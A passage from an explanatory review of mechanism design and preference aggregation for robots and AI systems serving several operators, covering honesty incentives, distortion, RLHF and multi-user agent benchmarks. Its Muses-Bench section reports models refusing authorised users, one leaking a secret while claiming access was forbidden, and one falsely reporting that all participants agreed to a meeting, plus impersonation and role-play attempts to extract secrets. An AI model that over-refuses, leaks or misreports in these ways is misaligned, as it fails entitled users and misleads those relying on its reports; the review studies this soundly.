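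Without such a mechanism, a tiny preference for honesty has much less effect. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2014) studies "truth-biased" voters, who vote honestly whenever their vote can't change the result. When strategic voting decides an election, the winner gets just enough votes to win, because any extra supporters vote for their real favourites instead, so every remaining dishonest vote affects the result. Similarly, in the three-person vote above, lying can still benefit a voter for about a third of preferences when κ is just above zero.

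A designer can also reduce what people gain from lying. The mechanism in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) usually chooses an option at random, strongly favouring those with high welfare. It limits each person's influence, so that one changed report can multiply the probability of any option by at most e^ε. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, nobody can gain more than 2ε by lying. With a small probability q, the mechanism instead ignores welfare, picks an option at random, and binds people to the preferences they reported.

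In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes. Occasionally it funds a random pair and sends each candidate to whichever of the two they claimed to prefer. Someone who lied may end up in the wrong programme. If each lie costs at least ℓ under some option, and that option comes up with probability at least p in these random draws, then honesty is best when

q × p × ℓ ≥ 2ε

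This is the same comparison as κL > G, where κL is the expected loss from lying and G is the largest possible gain. A robot could imitate the scheme by reserving a few rounds for each operator and doing exactly what that operator claimed to want.

The scheme needs a large group, because each person's influence has to be small. With three equally likely options and a loss of at least 0.2, the conditions in the paper require about 800 people. For a large group of n people, the average welfare lost is at most of order √(ln n / n), so it shrinks as the group grows. With two operators, either one can easily decide the outcome, so this approach offers little help.

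### What people do when their choices train a system

Recommendation systems provide some evidence about real behaviour, because watching a video or playing a song is both an experience and a demonstration. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model people who first choose what to watch and then receive recommendations based on those choices. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, some users stop choosing only by what they like once future recommendations matter enough to them. In their main example the future counts twice as much as the present, so κ is 1/2. A minority of users skip mainstream videos they would enjoy, to avoid being mistaken for the majority. Majority users watch what they like, because they would lose more than they gained by distorting their history.

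In this model, the system has the same objective as each user, yet users still distort their choices. They are more like a human who gives up some immediate reward to teach a robot than like an operator who misleads it at someone else's expense. In Haupt and colleagues' survey about TikTok, nearly 60 per cent of respondents reported deliberately shaping their feeds. One described watching videos from the right categories to the end, even when the videos didn't interest them.

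In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) compare signals that take users little time or effort with signals that take more. They built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each listened to two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some people that the system would rely more on "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song. In fact, the player chose songs at random throughout.

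People in the first group clicked "like" or "dislike" an average of 11.7 times, compared with 6.4 in the second. Clicking a button takes almost no effort and doesn't affect the current song, so its κ is close to zero. Listening time has a higher κ, because using it to send a message means sitting through a dull song or cutting a good one short. People who believed that listening time mattered varied it slightly more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

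This fits the idea that people manipulate signals more readily when they give up little by doing so, but it doesn't test lying directly, because someone who clicks "like" more often may be reporting more of their real tastes. Cen and colleagues also told a random half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people clicked more and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song, apparently skipping ahead to give the system more information. So some people seem willing to give up a little enjoyment to train a system, at least when the loss is a few seconds of a random song.

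## How much welfare is lost when only rankings are known

Even if every operator demonstrates honestly to avoid the loss from a false demonstration, the robot learns only each operator's favourite arm. In the example with two studies and a kitchen, a robot that counts favourites as votes chooses between the studies with equal probability. The pair then gets a total utility of 0.6, whereas the kitchen would have given them 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism, in which each operator reveals a complete ranking of the arms. The robot can then learn that operator 1 prefers the kitchen to operator 2's study, but not by how much.

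### Distortion

The usual measure of this loss is distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, trace it to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. For a given rule, it is the largest value, over all the utilities people might have, of

(total utility of the best arm) / (total utility the rule can be expected to obtain)

A rule with a distortion of 2 gets at least half of the best possible welfare, whatever people's utilities are.

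Anshelevich and colleagues give an example in which half of n people prefer option a and half prefer option b. Those who prefer a do so only slightly, valuing each option at about ½, while those who prefer b value it at 1 and a at 0. Option a is then worth n/4 in total and b is worth 3n/4. The rankings are evenly split, so a rule that uses only rankings may well pick a, for a distortion of 3. Choosing by coin toss gives a total of n/2 on average, which lowers the distortion to 1.5.

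Choosing the arm that most people rank first can lose more welfare as the number of arms grows. Suppose 18 people split evenly between three arms, and the robot breaks the tie in favour of arm 1. Arm 1's six supporters may value every arm at 1/3, arm 2's may value arm 2 at 1 and the others at 0, and arm 3's may value arms 2 and 3 at 1/2 each. Arm 1 is then worth 6 × 1/3 = 2 in total, while arm 2 is worth 2 + 6 + 3 = 11, or 5.5 times as much.

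With M arms, the winner may have only 1/M of the votes, and each of those voters may value it at only 1/M, so the distortion grows as M². *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) states that no deterministic rule that uses only top choices can improve on this rate. Deterministic rules can't improve on it with complete rankings either (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, 2024), so a robot has to randomise to gain much from rankings.

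### Naming arms one at a time

The follow-up paper by Fickinger and colleagues sets out the mechanism in full. It has M rounds, one for each arm:

1. In each round, every operator in turn names an arm.
2. If that operator has not named the arm before, the robot pulls it, and the arm earns 1/t points, where t is the number of the round. If the operator has named it before, nothing happens.
3. After each round, the robot stops with a fixed probability and chooses its final arm completely at random.
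4. If it gets through all the rounds without stopping, it chooses its final arm with probability proportional to the points.

Operators have two reasons to name their arms in true order. The first is that they get the direct result of each pull. An operator who names every arm eventually gets each result once, so the order changes only the timing, and Fickinger and colleagues assume that people prefer good results sooner. The chance of stopping gives even a perfectly patient operator a reason to want good results sooner. With three arms, this chance is about 21 per cent per round, so if operator 1 names the kitchen first, they lose 0.2 for certain and recover it in the second round only 79 per cent of the time, for an average loss of about 0.04.

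The second reason is that an early choice earns more points, so an operator who puts the kitchen first moves half a point from their favourite arm to their second favourite. Unlike the collegial mechanisms, this mechanism needs no minimum value of κ, because the direct result and the robot's final choice both favour the true order.

Operators can still gain by refusing to name a new arm. In the third round, operator 1 has only operator 2's study left, which is worth nothing to them. If they repeat their own study, the robot doesn't pull any arm, and operator 2's study gets a third of a point less. If the robot then picks by points, operator 1's expected utility rises from 0.33 to 0.36. A designer could easily fix this by making the robot require a new arm each time.

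The first paper gives the probability of a random choice in each round as 2^(−1/M), but the follow-up gives it as 1 − 2^(−1/M). With three arms, the first formula gives about 79 per cent per round, so the robot would ignore the points and pick at random 99 per cent of the time. With the follow-up's formula, the chance of getting through all M rounds without a random choice is (2^(−1/M))^M, which is one half for any number of arms. The proof of the mechanism's guarantee requires this even split, so the follow-up's formula must be the intended one.

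### The mechanism in the running example

If both operators are honest, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Operator 1 names | Operator 2 names | Points for each arm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arm 1 | Arm 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Arm 2 | Arm 2 | 1/2 each time |
| 3 | Arm 3 | Arm 1 | 1/3 |

Arms 1 and 3 finish with 4/3 points each and arm 2 with 1. A robot that picks by points chooses each study with probability 4/11 and the kitchen with probability 3/11, for an expected total utility of

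(4/11) × 0.6 + (3/11) × 0.8 + (4/11) × 0.6 ≈ 0.65

A completely random pick gives 0.67. The mechanism mixes this equally with a pick based on points and obtains about 0.66, a little better than the 0.6 from counting favourites but below the 0.8 from the best arm. The points-based pick does slightly worse than the random one here because two second places earn fewer points than a first and a last.

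No other way of scoring these rankings could guarantee a good result. Operators with utilities (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0, 0.02, 0.98) would give these same rankings, and for them the kitchen is a terrible choice. We can work out the best possible guarantee using *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a lottery over arms always does worst when each person values their top few arms equally and the rest at zero. With three arms, that leaves only three sets of utilities to check for each operator.

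Suppose the robot picks the kitchen with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin between the studies. Two of the possible cases determine the safest q. If both operators value the kitchen as much as their own study, the ratio of best to expected welfare is 2/(1 + q). If one cares only about their own study and the other likes all three rooms equally, the ratio is 8/(5 − 3q). Raising q lowers the first ratio and raises the second, and both equal 1.75 at q = 1/7. The safest lottery therefore picks the kitchen one time in seven and guarantees 57 per cent of the best possible welfare. For the running example's actual utilities it obtains only 0.63, because it is chosen to guard against the other possibilities as well.

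A designer who knows something about people's typical utilities can aim for a good average instead of a good worst case. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, show that if everyone's utilities come independently from one distribution that treats all arms alike, the rule with the highest expected welfare gives an arm points for its place in each person's ranking, equal to the expected utility of that place. When all unit-sum utilities over three arms are equally likely, first, second and third place earn 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18 points. The studies then score 0.72 each and the kitchen 0.56. When the robot knew only the favourites, it estimated 0.81 for each study and 0.39 for the kitchen, so the full rankings narrow the gap but still leave the kitchen behind.

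### Where the bound comes from

Fickinger and colleagues prove that their mechanism's distortion is at most of order √(M log M). Their proof relies on Boutilier and colleagues' analysis of the harmonic rule. This rule gives an arm 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then picks an arm with probability proportional to its points. The naming rounds award exactly these points.

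The fractions come from the unit-sum convention. If someone ranks an arm k-th, each of the k − 1 arms above it is worth at least as much to them. That person's utilities add up to 1, so the arm is worth at most 1/k to them. An arm's total points are therefore at least its total utility. N people award at most N(ln M + 1) points in total.

Now consider the best arm, and call its points high if they exceed N√((ln M + 1)/M).

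- If its points are high, the robot picks by points half the time and then has a good chance of choosing it. Overall, it picks the best arm with probability at least 1/(2√(M(ln M + 1))), and so gets at least that fraction of the best welfare.
- If its points are low, its total utility is low too, so the robot can't lose much by missing it. A random arm is worth N/M on average, and the robot picks at random half the time, which gives it at least N/(2M).

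In both cases, the distortion is at most

2√(M(ln M + 1))

The random half of the mechanism covers the second case, in which the points may give too little information.

This bound is very loose for small numbers of arms. A completely random choice among M arms has a distortion of at most M, and the bound improves on that only from 15 arms upwards. With three arms, the bound is 5.0, while a random choice has a distortion of at most 3. Ebadian and colleagues (2026) therefore compute exact worst cases for up to five arms and any number of people. They list the even mixture of harmonic points and a random arm as the "Golden Rule".

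| | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule found that awards points and doesn't use chance | 5.50 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| A random person's favourite | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Half harmonic points, half random arm | 2.28 | 2.75 | 3.17 |
| Harmonic points only | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best lottery based on points | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| No lottery can do better than | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

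Fickinger and colleagues' mechanism would do better without its random half, at least when there are few arms. With three arms, it is even slightly worse than copying a random operator. Near the mechanism's worst case, every operator values only the same one arm. The harmonic points give that arm a probability of 6/11 and a random pick gives it 1/3. Since the robot uses each method half the time, it chooses the arm only 44 per cent of the time.

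This weakness is more serious for a household with many options. If there are 100 arms and both operators want only the first, the mechanism picks it about one time in ten, while a robot that copied a random operator would pick it every time. Copying a random one of N people gives each person their favourite with probability at least 1/N, so it achieves at least 1/N of the best welfare, or half with two operators, however many arms there are. The bounds in terms of M are useful mainly for large groups that choose between relatively few options.

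### How the assumptions change the rate

Some loss is unavoidable for any rule that uses only rankings. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by dividing a large population into √M equal groups, each with a different favourite arm. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites a probability of 1/√M or less. The people in that group may care only about their favourite, while everyone else likes all the arms equally. The distortion is then at least √M/3.

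The 2024 paper by Ebadian and colleagues gives the first rule that achieves distortion of order √M. The rule starts by finding a lottery over committees, which are small sets of arms, chosen so that as many people as possible have something they like in the set. But people can gain by misreporting their rankings to rules of this kind. The paper cites a 2018 result by Bhaskar and colleagues that no strategyproof rule can have distortion below order √(M log M), so the harmonic rule has the best rate possible for a strategyproof rule. Requiring strategyproofness therefore increases the distortion by a factor of about √(log M), which is only around 2 for 100 arms.

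Requiring strategyproofness loses more welfare under a different convention, in which each person's worst arm is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. Rules that aren't strategyproof can still achieve order √M, but the best strategyproof rate becomes M^(2/3). For 1,000 arms, leaving out constants, the three rates are about 32 for √M, 83 for √(M log M) and 100 for M^(2/3). With no convention, one person may care enormously about an arm that the lottery rarely picks. Boutilier and colleagues show that no lottery can guarantee better than order M in this case, and choosing an arm at random without looking at the rankings already achieves that.

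Other assumptions remove the dependence on M entirely. In metric models, people and options are points in a space, and each person's loss from an option is their distance from it. If operators 1 and 2 are both close to the kitchen, and operator 1 is also close to their own study, then operator 2 can't be very far from that study. This makes rankings much more informative. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) gives a lottery with a distortion of at most 2.1248 for any number of options. No lottery can get below 2.1126. The metric assumption seems reasonable for choosing where to put a shared printer. It fits rooms less well, since two people can agree about the kitchen and not care about each other's studies.

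### What demonstration adds to a stated ranking

People could instead tell the robot their rankings. Ebadian and colleagues' 2024 paper notes, again citing Bhaskar and colleagues, that the harmonic rule is already strategyproof in that case. The rule chooses a person at random and then one of their arms, with better-ranked arms more likely, so nobody can affect what happens when the robot chooses someone else. Choosing a random arm half the time doesn't change this. The mechanism's strategyproofness and its bound therefore both come from the voting rule, and neither requires the robot to pull any arm before the final choice.

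Demonstration does give people a stronger reason to take care. In a group of 100, one person's ranking determines only a hundredth of the final lottery, so they lose almost nothing by ranking carelessly. If the robot pulls whatever they name, a careless choice affects them immediately. Some people may also find it easier to choose the robot's next action than to rank a list of options.

However, by the last round every operator has made the robot pull every arm, including the ones they like least, so the naming rounds are worth no more on average than random choices. In the running example, the six pulls give the pair a total of 4.0, compared with 4.8 for cleaning the kitchen six times. Distortion excludes this loss because it is calculated only from the final choice. With 30 rooms and two operators, the robot would need 60 pulls, and the mechanism is unusable if pulling some of the arms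 is dangerous or irreversible. Asking the operators to write down their rankings would avoid these pulls.

Even after many demonstrations, the robot has no information about how strongly each person prefers one arm to another. The 2024 paper cites a result by Amanatidis and colleagues that distortion can be kept below a constant by asking each person for the utilities of about log²M arms in addition to a ranking. But this result does not address incentives, and people can exaggerate the utilities they report.

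### Distortion in the training of language models

Developers who train language models on human feedback also learn mostly from comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how this affects users' average utility. In its model, each user assigns every possible response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by the noisy-choice formula, with the same β for everyone.

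The analysis covers three training methods. The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one reward function to everybody's comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward function but is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

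(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves exactly this, and RLHF's distortion is at most the square of it if the model is free to choose any response.

| β | Nash learning | Upper limit for unconstrained RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

Unlike in the voting results, the number of options doesn't appear, because noisy choices contain some information about the intensity of preferences. The loss grows with β because choice probabilities level off. At β = 10, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first almost every time, and would do so almost as often if the first were worth only 0.6. Suppose 4.8 per cent of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every comparison comes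 out at 50–50 over the whole population. Response a has five times the average utility of any other, but no amount of comparison data can identify it.

The robot with two operators is in a better position because it knows who is driving and sees many choices from each person. If it also knows β, its distortion eventually falls to 1. Gölz and colleagues make the same point about users who answer the same comparisons many times. If each user answers only once, adding more users does not remove the loss.

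The type of question also matters. When the robot pooled the operators' pulls at β = 10, the kitchen looked like the worst arm. If the operators instead compare rooms two at a time, operator 1 prefers their own study to the kitchen 88 per cent of the time, and operator 2 prefers the kitchen to operator 1's study 98 per cent of the time. In the pooled answers, the kitchen wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with either study, so Nash learning would choose it. The kitchen wins more than half of these comparisons at every finite β, but at β = 50 its margin above half is about two in 100,000, too small to detect in any realistic data set.

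A different pattern of mistakes would remove the problem. Gölz and colleagues cite an observation by Caragiannis and Procaccia that if people vote for each option with a probability equal to its utility, each option's vote total will, on average, equal its total utility. Operators who behaved like this would together pull arm 1 in 30 per cent of rounds, arm 2 in 40 per cent and arm 3 in 30 per cent, and the robot could choose the most popular arm. But there seems to be little reason to expect people to make mistakes in exactly these proportions.

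In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, RLHF does much worse when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, as developers usually require. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and has no limit if the pairs of responses are sampled in a correlated way. In their example, users mostly compare responses a and b with a popular third response, which the model is hardly allowed to give. The fitted reward reflects those comparisons and is a poor guide to how a compares with b. A tiny minority that loves b can then make it look better than a, even though a is far more useful on average. Nash learning keeps the same distortion as before, because it compares its lottery directly with the other lotteries the model may use.

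In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model would have given before training. They prove that if the two match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has a distortion of order β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. RLHF therefore looks much less fragile if developers collect comparisons of the model's own responses.

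A language model can also give different users different responses, whereas a robot shared by two people can't clean both of their favourite rooms at once. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that achieves the Nash-learning bound within each of many overlapping groups of users. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the model is free to choose it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

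## Robots and software agents that answer to several people

In the theory, people who want different things take turns driving one robot. Many real robots also have several operators, but the operators usually want the same thing. Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) note in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* that search and rescue teams commonly have two or more people per robot. A single drone may need several people, for example a pilot to steer it and someone else to manage its cameras. Such teams divide the work, so the robot seldom has to weigh one operator's wishes against another's.

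### Several people at the controls

*Ouija 2000*, an early internet robot and art installation by Goldberg, Solomon and colleagues, combined everybody's input instead. An industrial robot arm carried the pointer of an online Ouija board, and each visitor could play with up to twenty others at a time. *Tele-Direction*, a paper on group control of a remote agent, describes how a server merged the players' mouse clicks into a single command. The artists linked this to the central limit theorem, because combining many independent estimates improves accuracy. If twenty players aim at the same letter and each misses by about 10 centimetres in a random direction, their average misses by only about 2 centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues cite a related experiment by Goldberg's team in which groups did better than individuals in noisy environments.

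Averaging works less well when the players disagree. If half aim at one letter and half at another, the pointer stops in between, perhaps at a letter nobody chose. Players can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose the pointer moves along a line from 0 to 100, and two players want it at 60 and 90. If both are honest, it stops at 75. But each can aim further out to pull the average their way, and the first player wins only because they have more room to do so. The second player can go no further than 100, so the first aims at 20 and the pointer stops at 60.

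Nguyen and colleagues tested whether two operators with a shared goal make better decisions than one. They recruited 100 people online, and each completed 100 trials. In every trial, the participant drove two identical-looking simulated robots towards a narrow gap for six seconds each. One robot responded to the controls after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. The participant then chose the robot that seemed more responsive and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Two correct choices in a row made the next trial harder, and a mistake made it easier.

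The researchers excluded people who chose correctly less than 65 per cent of the time or nearly always gave the same confidence rating, which left 80. They then matched up the recorded choices of every possible pair, 3,160 in all, so no two people worked together. When two people had faced the same delays and chosen different robots, the joint decision was the choice of whoever had been more confident. The joint decision was right more often than the choice of the pair's better performer.

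The benefit shrank as the gap in skill between the two people in a pair grew. When one person's success rate was more than 8 percentage points above the other's, following that person worked better. The benefit also depended on how well people's confidence matched whether they were right. The study measured this as, roughly, the chance that someone was more confident in a correct choice than in a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means their confidence carried no information. When both people scored below 0.55, following the better performer worked better. Confidence was a useful guide if at least one of them scored above 0.65.

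The study's finding that the less confident choice did worse than a coin toss adds nothing new. When two people disagree about two robots, exactly one person is right, so the less confident choice must do worse than chance whenever the more confident one does better. The reported certainty (p < 0.0001) seems too high, because the tests treat the pairs as independent although each participant belongs to 79 of them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that perceived competence and status can matter a great deal when two people actually decide together.

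Confidence is useful in this task because one robot actually is more responsive. When operators want different things, a confidence rating becomes a claim about how much they care, and they lose nothing directly by overstating it. In the example with two studies and a kitchen, both operators would benefit from reporting a 4. Even if they were honest, the rule could only choose between their proposals, so it would never pick the kitchen.

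### Learning from many operators' recordings

Robot makers often collect demonstrations from many operators and train one policy on all of them. Most of these methods copy actions instead of inferring rewards. The simplest kind trains the policy to minimise the squared distance between its action and the recorded one, so it averages the operators' actions when they differ. Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle, and half the operators steer 30 degrees left while the other half steer 30 degrees right. Steering left gives an average squared error of 0.5 × 60² = 1,800, because it matches half the operators exactly and is 60 degrees out for the other half. Driving straight ahead is always 30 degrees out, which gives a lower error of 900, so the policy learns to drive into the obstacle.

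Newer policies avoid this by keeping the alternatives separate. A diffusion policy learns the whole distribution of recorded actions and draws one from it by refining random numbers over several steps, which takes time and is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method, in which a network proposes several actions at once. Training adjusts only the proposal closest to the operator's real action, so different proposals come to represent different ways of doing the task. The network also learns to score each proposal by predicting how close it will be to what an operator did, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. On real humanoid robots that loaded a dishwasher and wiped a whiteboard, this method worked better than both diffusion and simple copying.

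Either side of an obstacle may suit everybody, but the choice between two people's studies does not. A diffusion policy trained on equal numbers of recordings from both operators would clean each study about half the time and never the kitchen, much like a robot that copies a random operator. A scored policy works more like a vote. If 60 per cent of recordings go left and 40 per cent go right, the expected errors are 1,440 for left and 2,160 for right, so the robot always goes left. Applied to the two studies, this would favour whoever had recorded more demonstrations. (A leftover proposal to drive straight ahead would have an error of only 900 and beat both, so the method depends on training to move every proposal away from the middle.)

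Choosing between proposals by their chance of success would not solve the problem either, because the robot could succeed fully at cleaning either operator 1's study or operator 2's. To choose between them, it needs information about how much each person values each result, which recordings of successful actions don't contain.

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) distinguish teachers who differ in skill from teachers who want different things. Their method assumes that people sometimes demonstrate an action slightly different from the one they meant. For each recorded action, the robot considers every action within a distance Δ and looks for a simple, consistent policy that stays within these limits. They tested the method with 20 human demonstrators, in experiments which included teaching a robot arm to play air hockey, and report that it generally learned better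 than existing methods. They recommend it when teachers share an intent, even if their skills differ.

The same correction could do harm when teachers have different goals. Suppose one worker wants parts placed at one spot and another wants them 10 centimetres away. If Δ is 5 centimetres or more, placing every part halfway between the two spots is consistent with all the demonstrations. The robot would mistake the disagreement for clumsiness, and neither worker would get what they wanted.

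### One policy for each group of users

When each person has their own robot, a designer can avoid many conflicts by training more than one policy. If two robots served operators 1 and 2, each could clean its owner's study, for a total of 1.2 instead of the 0.8 from the shared kitchen. But a separate policy is hard to learn from a few answers by one person, and every new policy needs testing. In the United States, for example, makers of powered exoskeletons for medical use must validate the software and evaluate the device clinically.

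Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC, which trains one policy for each group of people with similar preferences. Each user watches short recordings of a robot moving and labels each one good or bad. The method then has four steps:

1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. It uses everybody's recordings but none of the labels, so mistakes in labelling can't affect this step.
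2. PREC divides users into a fixed number of groups and fits a reward function to each group's labels.
3. It moves each user to the group whose reward function best explains their labels, then refits the reward functions. It repeats this eight times. Labels from outside a group count for 5 per cent as much as those from inside, which stops small groups from relying on too little data.
4. It trains one policy to maximise each group's reward.

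The users in the experiments were computer programs. In each of four simulated walking or running tasks, 30 of these programs scored recordings of movement on three features, such as stability, energy use and regularity of gait. Each program had three weights that added up to 1, and labelled a recording good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Each program labelled 50 or 100 recordings, depending on the task. In some runs, the researchers added errors that changed 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

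The researchers compared PREC with a single policy trained on everyone's labels, a separate policy for each user, and three earlier methods for learning from varied preferences. They measured welfare by the average utility, the geometric mean of utilities, and the average utility of the worst-off 30 per cent. The first two match the sum and the Nash product, and the third is a milder version of the egalitarian minimum. Without labelling errors, PREC with three or five groups did best on all three measures in all four tasks. This advantage largely remained when they added errors.

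More data changed the result. In a hopping-robot task, separate policies had the highest average and geometric mean once each user provided 500 labels. That makes sense, because if 30 users gave 50 labels each and were split into three equal groups, each group would also have 500 labels. The single shared policy did surprisingly well for the worst-off users when labels were scarce, but got much worse for them between 100 and 500 labels per user. Learning more about conflicting preferences doesn't help much when the robot still has to follow one compromise between them.

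Kim and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. For a simulated two-legged walker, the worst-off users averaged 0.481 with the full method, but only 0.188 with the first step and the sharing of labels between groups both removed. These results need some care because, for one version of the method, the reported geometric mean (0.421) is higher than the ordinary average (0.413), which is mathematically impossible. They also say that removing both parts gives the weakest version, but for the hopping robot, removing only the first step was worse.

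The task is easier than it would be with real people because every user applies the same threshold of 0.5 when labeling recordings, so "good" means the same thing from each of them. Some real people may be harder to please than others, and labels alone can't show whether someone who rejects most recordings has strong preferences or high standards.

PREC also assumes that users are honest. The added errors include random choices, accidental reversals and paying too much attention to the end of a recording, but no user mislabels a recording to get a better policy. A real user might have reason to, because their labels affect them only through the group's policy. They could exaggerate to pull that policy towards their own tastes, or answer like a member of another group whose policy suits them better. Some users in Haupt and colleagues' model of recommendation systems behave similarly.

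### Language-model agents with several users

Language-model agents can ask people what they want, so they rely less on inference from behaviour. They still have to keep track of who said what and decide whose instructions to follow. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on this with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. They point out that developers usually train models on conversations with a single user, and that the interfaces they tested put everyone's messages into the single user role, with names attached.

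In the first task, colleagues with different levels of authority give instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive wants to halt the development of a product, and an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a blog. The model must choose which requests to accept and, in a separate test, carry out the valid ones. In the second task, the model guards confidential information, such as salaries, that only some users may see. Other users may falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or use role-play to get the information. In the third task, the model arranges a meeting between people with different calendars. In half the cases, they reveal some of their constraints only when asked. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models.

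| Model | Chooses the right requests | Carries them out | Keeps secrets | Helps authorised users | Arranges a valid meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
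| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.0 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 32.2 |

The score in the first column falls when a model accepts requests it should refuse or refuses requests it should accept. For example, a model scores 57 if it accepts two of the four requests it should accept and one it should refuse. Newer models mostly do better than older ones, so these failures may not last long.

Models often protected secrets by refusing people who were entitled to see them. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it failed on about four in ten authorised requests. Other models protected secrets less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to open a vault, then gave away a secret session number while still saying that access was forbidden.

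Arranging meetings was the hardest task. Llama 3 70B reported that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although one participant had just said that he had to maintain a critical system then. To find out why meetings were so difficult, the researchers replaced the participants with a single organiser who answered from everybody's calendars. With the same constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models in this test. Keeping track of separate people therefore seems to cause much of the difficulty.

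The evidence that conflict itself makes models less accurate is weaker. Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 94.2 to 86.8. But when the researchers removed the conflict from these cases by showing the model only the request of a user with the highest authority, the results varied. Qwen3 30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o mini by about 6, GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse. Some of the drop may have occurred because the instructions in these cases were harder. Giving models an explicit list of users and a procedure for settling conflicts didn't consistently help either.

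Other language models played the users in the second and third tasks. Human raters found most of 60 sampled cases plausible, but success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the participants. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent would fail in a real office.

Muses-Bench measures whether models obey rules about whose wishes count, not whether they can find a fair compromise. Yang and colleagues write the agent's goal as a weighted sum of users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy, but they fix the weights and rules in advance. This removes most of the welfare problem and changes how people can cheat. If rank settles every conflict, the person at the top has no reason to misstate what they want. A junior user has more to gain by impersonating someone else, as in the attempts to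 get confidential information. Exaggeration could still work when scheduling meetings. Someone free on Monday who prefers Tuesday can say Monday is impossible, and the benchmark would count a Tuesday meeting as a success.

Another arrangement gives each person their own agent and lets the agents negotiate. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, developed a 75-item test for agents that represent one person in dealings with someone else, such as a vendor. The agent has to resist pressure and keep its principal's secrets without refusing the principal's own reasonable requests. Using separate agents makes it clearer whom each one serves, but the agents still have to settle their principals' disagreement.

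### Evidence from real people

Real people have taken part in tests of some parts of the theory, while other tests have used only simulations.

| Claim | Study | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy-choice model can predict people's routes | Ziebart and colleagues | 25 taxi drivers |
| People act differently when they know a system is learning from them | Cen and colleagues | 657 music listeners |
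| Two operators with one goal can decide better than one | Nguyen and colleagues | 80 people, paired afterwards |
| A robot can learn from imperfect teachers with one goal | Sagheb and Losey | 20 demonstrators |
| A few policies can serve people with different preferences | Kim and colleagues | 30 simulated users |
| Operators with conflicting goals can gain by misleading a robot | Fickinger and colleagues | Two simulated operators |
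| Operators become honest when their own demonstrations matter enough to them | Fickinger and colleagues | Two simulated operators |

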